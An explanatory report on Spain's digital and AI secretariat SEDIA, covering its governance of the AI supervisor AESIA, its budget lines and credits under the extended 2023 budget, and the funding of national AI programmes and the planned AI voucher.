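The Secretary of State is responsible for promoting AI and also presides over AESIA, the agency that can penalise its misuse. AESIA may therefore be reluctant to act against a company or public body that SEDIA wants to succeed or whose project it has funded. Political pressure is possible too, because the cabinet appoints the Secretary of State and can remove her at any time.

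The government made AESIA a state agency, though under Spanish law it could have made it an "independent administrative authority", a form over which ministries normally have less control. Calviño's old ministry had links with two such authorities, the competition and securities regulators.

The statute contains safeguards. AESIA has its own assets and manages its own affairs. Article 8 commits it to "technical independence", based on the training, professionalism and individual responsibility of its staff, and to full autonomy in carrying out its functions. Companies can challenge its decisions in court. It must submit its accounts to the national Court of Auditors and report on its work to parliament, although the report goes through the ministry.

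Article 8 is in effect the official, but only partial, answer to the objection. It protects the judgement of individual specialists better than that of the agency's leadership, since the president can issue guidelines and chooses whom to propose as director. Article 70 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. AESIA could meet that standard in practice, and a structural conflict of interest does not prove that anyone has interfered in a case. But the government could have made interference harder by giving the presidency to someone outside SEDIA.

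Moving AESIA to another ministry would not entirely remove the conflict, because its statute makes it responsible for promoting the AI market as well as for supervision. A stricter separation would also require transferring those promotional tasks to SEDIA.

### Changes since November 2024

Royal Decree 466/2026 also made a small change to the ministry's structure, moving an information technology division from the State Agency for Digital Administration to the under-secretariat. It did not change the articles on SEDIA, and it uses the 2024 names for the AI and data directorates, so SEDIA very probably still has the structure it received in November 2024.

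| | February 2020 | February 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main divisions of SEDIA | General Secretariat for Digital Administration | Digitalisation and AI; Data; Strategic Planning and Language Economy | Digital and Audiovisual Services; AI; Data |
| Who runs shared government IT | SEDIA | Secretariat of State for the Civil Service | State Agency for Digital Administration |
| Who oversees INCIBE | SEDIA | SEDIA | SETID |
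| Who regulates audiovisual services | SETID | SETID | SEDIA |
| Bodies attached through SEDIA | Red.es | Red.es and AESIA | Red.es and AESIA |

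## How is it funded, and how much does it control?

SEDIA has an ordinary budget of about €230 million a year, and almost two-thirds of it goes to Red.es. The larger sums that ministers announce for AI and digitalisation come mostly from the Recovery Plan, Spain's programme for spending the European Union's post-pandemic funds. The finance ministry lists that money under a separate heading for the whole digital ministry, so the main budget tables don't show SEDIA's share.

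### How to find SEDIA in the state budget

The Spanish budget classifies each sum in three ways. A section and a service code identify who holds the money, a programme code gives its purpose, and a chapter gives its economic type, such as wages or grants. The amounts are credits, which authorise spending up to a limit but do not show how much was spent.

The digital ministry is Section 33 and SEDIA is service 33.04. In Ministerio de Hacienda's *Presupuesto por programas*, SEDIA's €229.5 million falls under three programmes:

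- 461N, the ministry's management and general services (€4.5 million);
- 467G, research and development for the information society (€36.2 million);
- 467I, technological innovation in telecommunications (€188.8 million).

The programme titles are not much help. SEDIA's largest programme by far has "telecommunications" in its name, although that is SETID's field.

The finance ministry labels these figures "2025-P", where P stands for *prorrogado*, or extended. They are very probably the credits for 2026. The volume has a 2026 publication number, and the ministry used the label "2023-P" for the budget it extended into 2024.

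| Chapter | Type of spending | SEDIA's credits (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff | 10.3 |
| 2 | Running costs | 0.9 |
| 4 | Current transfers | 2.6 |
| 6 | Direct investment | 19.5 |
| 7 | Capital transfers, including grants to companies | 35.4 |
| 8 | Loans and capital contributions | 160.8 |
| | Total | 229.5 |

About 5% of SEDIA's spending goes to staff and running costs. Chapter 8 (financial assets) accounts for 70%, mostly because SEDIA finances Red.es through capital contributions.

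One AI line, 33.04.467G.871, for example, allocates €15 million under a title that translates as "Contribution to Red.es for innovation in artificial intelligence". SEDIA holds the credit (33.04) for information-society research (467G), and the 87 in the last part of the code denotes a capital contribution. SEDIA therefore puts the money into Red.es rather than paying it to AI companies. Red.es then has to turn it into projects, and the budget line doesn't specify any.

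In September 2026 María González Veracruz, as chair of Red.es, announced a €40 million scheme to develop AI models for start-ups and small firms (Rodriguez, 2026, *Red.es invertirá 40 millones para encontrar proyectos de IA*). The €15 million line could not cover that in a single year, so Red.es must either have other money for it or be spreading the cost.

### Four sums that are easy to confuse

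| Sum | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's total | €7,513 million | All of Section 33, including the Recovery Plan and the civil service |
| SEDIA's own credits | €229.5 million | Service 33.04 only |
| SEDIA's payments to Red.es | €144.3 million | Part of SEDIA's own credits |
| Multi-year programmes | For example, €1,500 million for the 2024 AI strategy | Several years and several public bodies |

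SEDIA's budget appropriations are about 3% of the ministry's total. About €5,056 million of that total is Recovery Plan money, and another €1,937 million pays for civil servants' health cover and other benefits unrelated to digital policy.

The money for Red.es also includes €20 million that Red.es, as INCIBE's shareholder, must pass on to INCIBE. After paying Red.es and INCIBE, SEDIA has about €82 million left for its own staff, investments, loans and grants. The grants include €5 million for the foundation behind Barcelona's Mobile World Capital, €1 million for an association building a data-sharing network, and €800,000 for the organiser of the South Summit start-up conference.

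In addition to the €229.5 million, SEDIA transfers €5 million to AESIA, the AI supervisor. The €5 million is AESIA's entire budget, and €3 million of it goes on staff. AESIA therefore depends financially on the secretariat whose head chairs it. It receives a third of what SEDIA gives Red.es in a single budget line for AI innovation.

SEDIA's influence extends well beyond its own budget because the Secretary of State chairs Red.es. In the Recovery Plan part of the budget, the finance ministry assigns Red.es at least €1,220 million. Most of this, €1,141 million, is for Kit Digital, a programme of grants that help small firms and the self-employed buy digital tools. SEDIA's contribution brings Red.es's budget to more than €1,360 million, about six times SEDIA's own budget. The Secretary of State has a good deal of say over that money, but the Recovery Plan fixes the purpose of most of it.

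### What did SEDIA receive in 2021, 2022 and 2023?

Parliament has passed only three budgets since Sánchez created SEDIA, those for 2021, 2022 and 2023. SEDIA spent its first year under the extended 2018 budget. In the three new budgets, its ordinary appropriations were in Section 27, which covered Nadia Calviño's economics ministry. Section 33 of the original 2023 budget covered the universities ministry, not SEDIA.

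Recovery Plan money is harder to attribute. The 2022 edition of Ministerio de Hacienda's *Presupuestos Generales del Estado* lists it under separate services with codes ending in .50, one for each ministry that received any (the digital ministry's equivalent today is 33.50). The tables do not divide this money between secretariats of state, so they give no figure for SEDIA. In its draft budget for 2023, the Ministerio de Hacienda assigned €4,834 million of Recovery Plan money to Calviño's whole ministry. That sum does not show SEDIA's share, because the ministry also had to pay for programmes such as 5G networks and broadband.

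SEDIA's ordinary credits for 2023 were probably higher than today's €229.5 million, because it still ran the government's shared computer systems then. The State Agency for Digital Administration now does that work with about €50 million from the Secretariat of State for the Civil Service. Adding this and AESIA's €5 million to SEDIA's current credits gives roughly €285 million for 2023. This is an estimate, because the finance ministry may have changed other lines when it extended the budget. The method does not work for 2021 or 2022, when parliament approved different amounts.

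### Running on a 2023 budget in 2026

The budget in force in December 2026 is still the one for 2023, which parliament passed as Law 31/2022. Under the Spanish constitution, the old budget continues automatically if parliament has not approved a new one by 1 January. *Presupuestos prorrogados* (Rueda, 2026) describes this rule as insurance against a government shutdown. Spain has used it for 2024, 2025 and 2026. *Qué pasa con los Presupuestos tras el adelanto electoral* (Pardillo, 2026) reports that the parliamentary term that ended this autumn was the first since the return of democracy in which parliament passed no budget.

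An extended budget can differ from the original. After the digital ministry separated from the economics ministry in late 2023, the finance ministry gave it Section 33 and moved the relevant credits there, starting with the budget extended into 2024. The finance ministry also created entries for new bodies. The 2023 draft listed the competition authority as the only agency of its type under Calviño's ministry, whereas the current tables include both AESIA and the State Agency for Digital Administration.

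The November 2024 exchange of cybersecurity and audiovisual services between SEDIA and SETID has had less effect on the budget. SEDIA still holds €3.5 million for INCIBE and the €20 million that goes through Red.es. SETID still has about €11 million for the audiovisual industry, including €4 million to develop Spain as a production hub. Some of SEDIA's budget lines are still named after Digital Spain 2025, an agenda whose end date has passed.

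These mismatches are fairly small, and the government can move credits during the year, so the two secretariats may have settled them in practice. The larger problem is that the starting amounts reflect decisions from 2022, which Parliament approved before the AI Act became law, before AESIA existed and before the 2024 AI strategy. Any new priority has to compete for transferred credits or be funded from outside the ordinary budget.

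Extending the budget also makes its tables a less reliable guide to how the government spends money. Rueda reported that Spain had already paid pensions with European funds while working under the 2023 budget. If so, a budget credit for digital policy is weak evidence that the money was spent on it.

### The AI strategies and the plan for public administration

The government announced a funding figure with each of Spain's two national AI strategies. Sánchez presented the first in December 2020 with €600 million of public investment for 2021 to 2023. The Recovery Plan, completed the following spring, included a €500 million component for the same strategy. The two figures largely cover the same money, so adding them would overstate the total.

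The 2024 strategy had €1,500 million in funding, mainly from the Recovery Plan and its later extension. The government presented this as additional to the first €600 million.

SEDIA was responsible for both strategies, but it was never the only body spending the money. The present budget allocates €86.6 million to the AI component of the Recovery Plan under programme 46PR. Of this, €43.7 million is for private companies, €30 million (about a third) is for Red.es to run AI funding competitions, €7.5 million is for regional governments and €5.4 million is for the ministry's direct investment. The companies' share most likely comes through the ministry's own grant programmes, which SEDIA's grants unit administers.

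The plan for digitalising public administration was worth €3,165 million, more than twice as much as the 2024 AI strategy. SEDIA coordinated it for about three years through the General Secretariat for Digital Administration, which was part of SEDIA until early 2024. SEDIA did not control most of the money, much of which went to other ministries, regional governments and local councils for their own systems. Two of the plan's budget lines are still in Section 33, with €233.4 million for modernising central government and €221.3 million for regional and local authorities.

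### How much of the money has SEDIA spent?

No reliable spending rate exists for SEDIA as a whole. IGAE, the state's internal auditor, reports monthly on each programme's final credits, recognised obligations (bills the state accepts that it owes) and payments, but two of SEDIA's three programmes also pay for other parts of the ministry. The central government's share of programme 467G belongs to SEDIA alone, but at €36.2 million it is too small to represent the rest.

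When SEDIA pays a capital contribution to Red.es, the state's accounts record the money as spent, even if Red.es has not yet chosen any projects. The ministry can therefore have a high spending rate while companies wait a long time for grants. A more useful measure would be how much Red.es and the ministry have paid to final recipients, and what those recipients achieved with the money.

Official criticism has focused on those results. A resolution published in the BOE (2025) on 16 December 2025 urged SEDIA to assess the effectiveness and efficiency of its grants for the information society (TSI) and for digital enabling technologies, including AI (THD). It also asked SEDIA to consider changing the grants' structure and procedures, or replacing the grants with potentially more effective incentives. Its form is typical of resolutions from the parliamentary committee that follows up the Court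 of Auditors' reports. The criticism is serious because it applies to the grant model itself, not only to the pace of payment.

Critics have also attacked the government for going so long without a new budget. Spain passed 1,000 days without one in September 2026, and Euronews' *España cumple 1.000 días sin presupuestos* (2026) quotes a description of this as "a theft from the citizens". Economía Digital's *Sánchez cierra la legislatura sin aprobar nuevos Presupuestos por primera vez* (2026) attributes the lack of a budget to the government not having enough votes in parliament. This explains SEDIA's frozen ordinary credits well, but it is a poor excuse for any delay in spending Recovery Plan money, because the government extended those much larger credits too.

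### Who will run the €600 million AI voucher?

The government had not publicly settled this by the end of September 2026. Sánchez announced the €600 million voucher on 21 September to help small firms and the self-employed adopt AI (Europa Press, *Sánchez anuncia un bono de 600 millones*, 2026). MuyPymes' *Bono IA para pymes* (2026) put the target at 25,000 companies, or an average of €24,000 each. Eight days after the announcement, the scheme was still being designed, according to a private company's article in Región Digital, *El Bono IA 2027* (2026).

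Red.es is the most likely manager because it already runs Kit Digital, a similar programme for much the same firms. SEDIA would then set the policy and Red.es would handle the applications. MuyPymes warned that the voucher could again lead suppliers to compete to push generic packages. Red.es would have to guard against that when it approves suppliers and the services they can offer.

It is also unclear whether the money is new. The voucher is worth more than two and a half times SEDIA's annual credits, so SEDIA could not pay for it from its ordinary budget. Recovery Plan money would also be hard to use, because EU countries had to meet their targets under the recovery fund by 31 August 2026, three weeks before the announcement. The government could use money it had already placed in a public fund or company, or move credits from elsewhere. In either case, much of the €600 million would be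 repurposed money.

The decision now very probably falls to the next government. An acting government cannot send parliament a budget bill, so the 2023 budget will almost certainly continue into January 2027. Two days before the Partido Popular won the November election, its finance chief, Juan Bravo, said the party would first extend the current budget and then pass new ones for 2027 and 2028 (Barrionuevo, 2026, *El PP quiere sacar adelante dos Presupuestos Generales en 2027*). Until the first new budget passes, the voucher has no budget line of its own.
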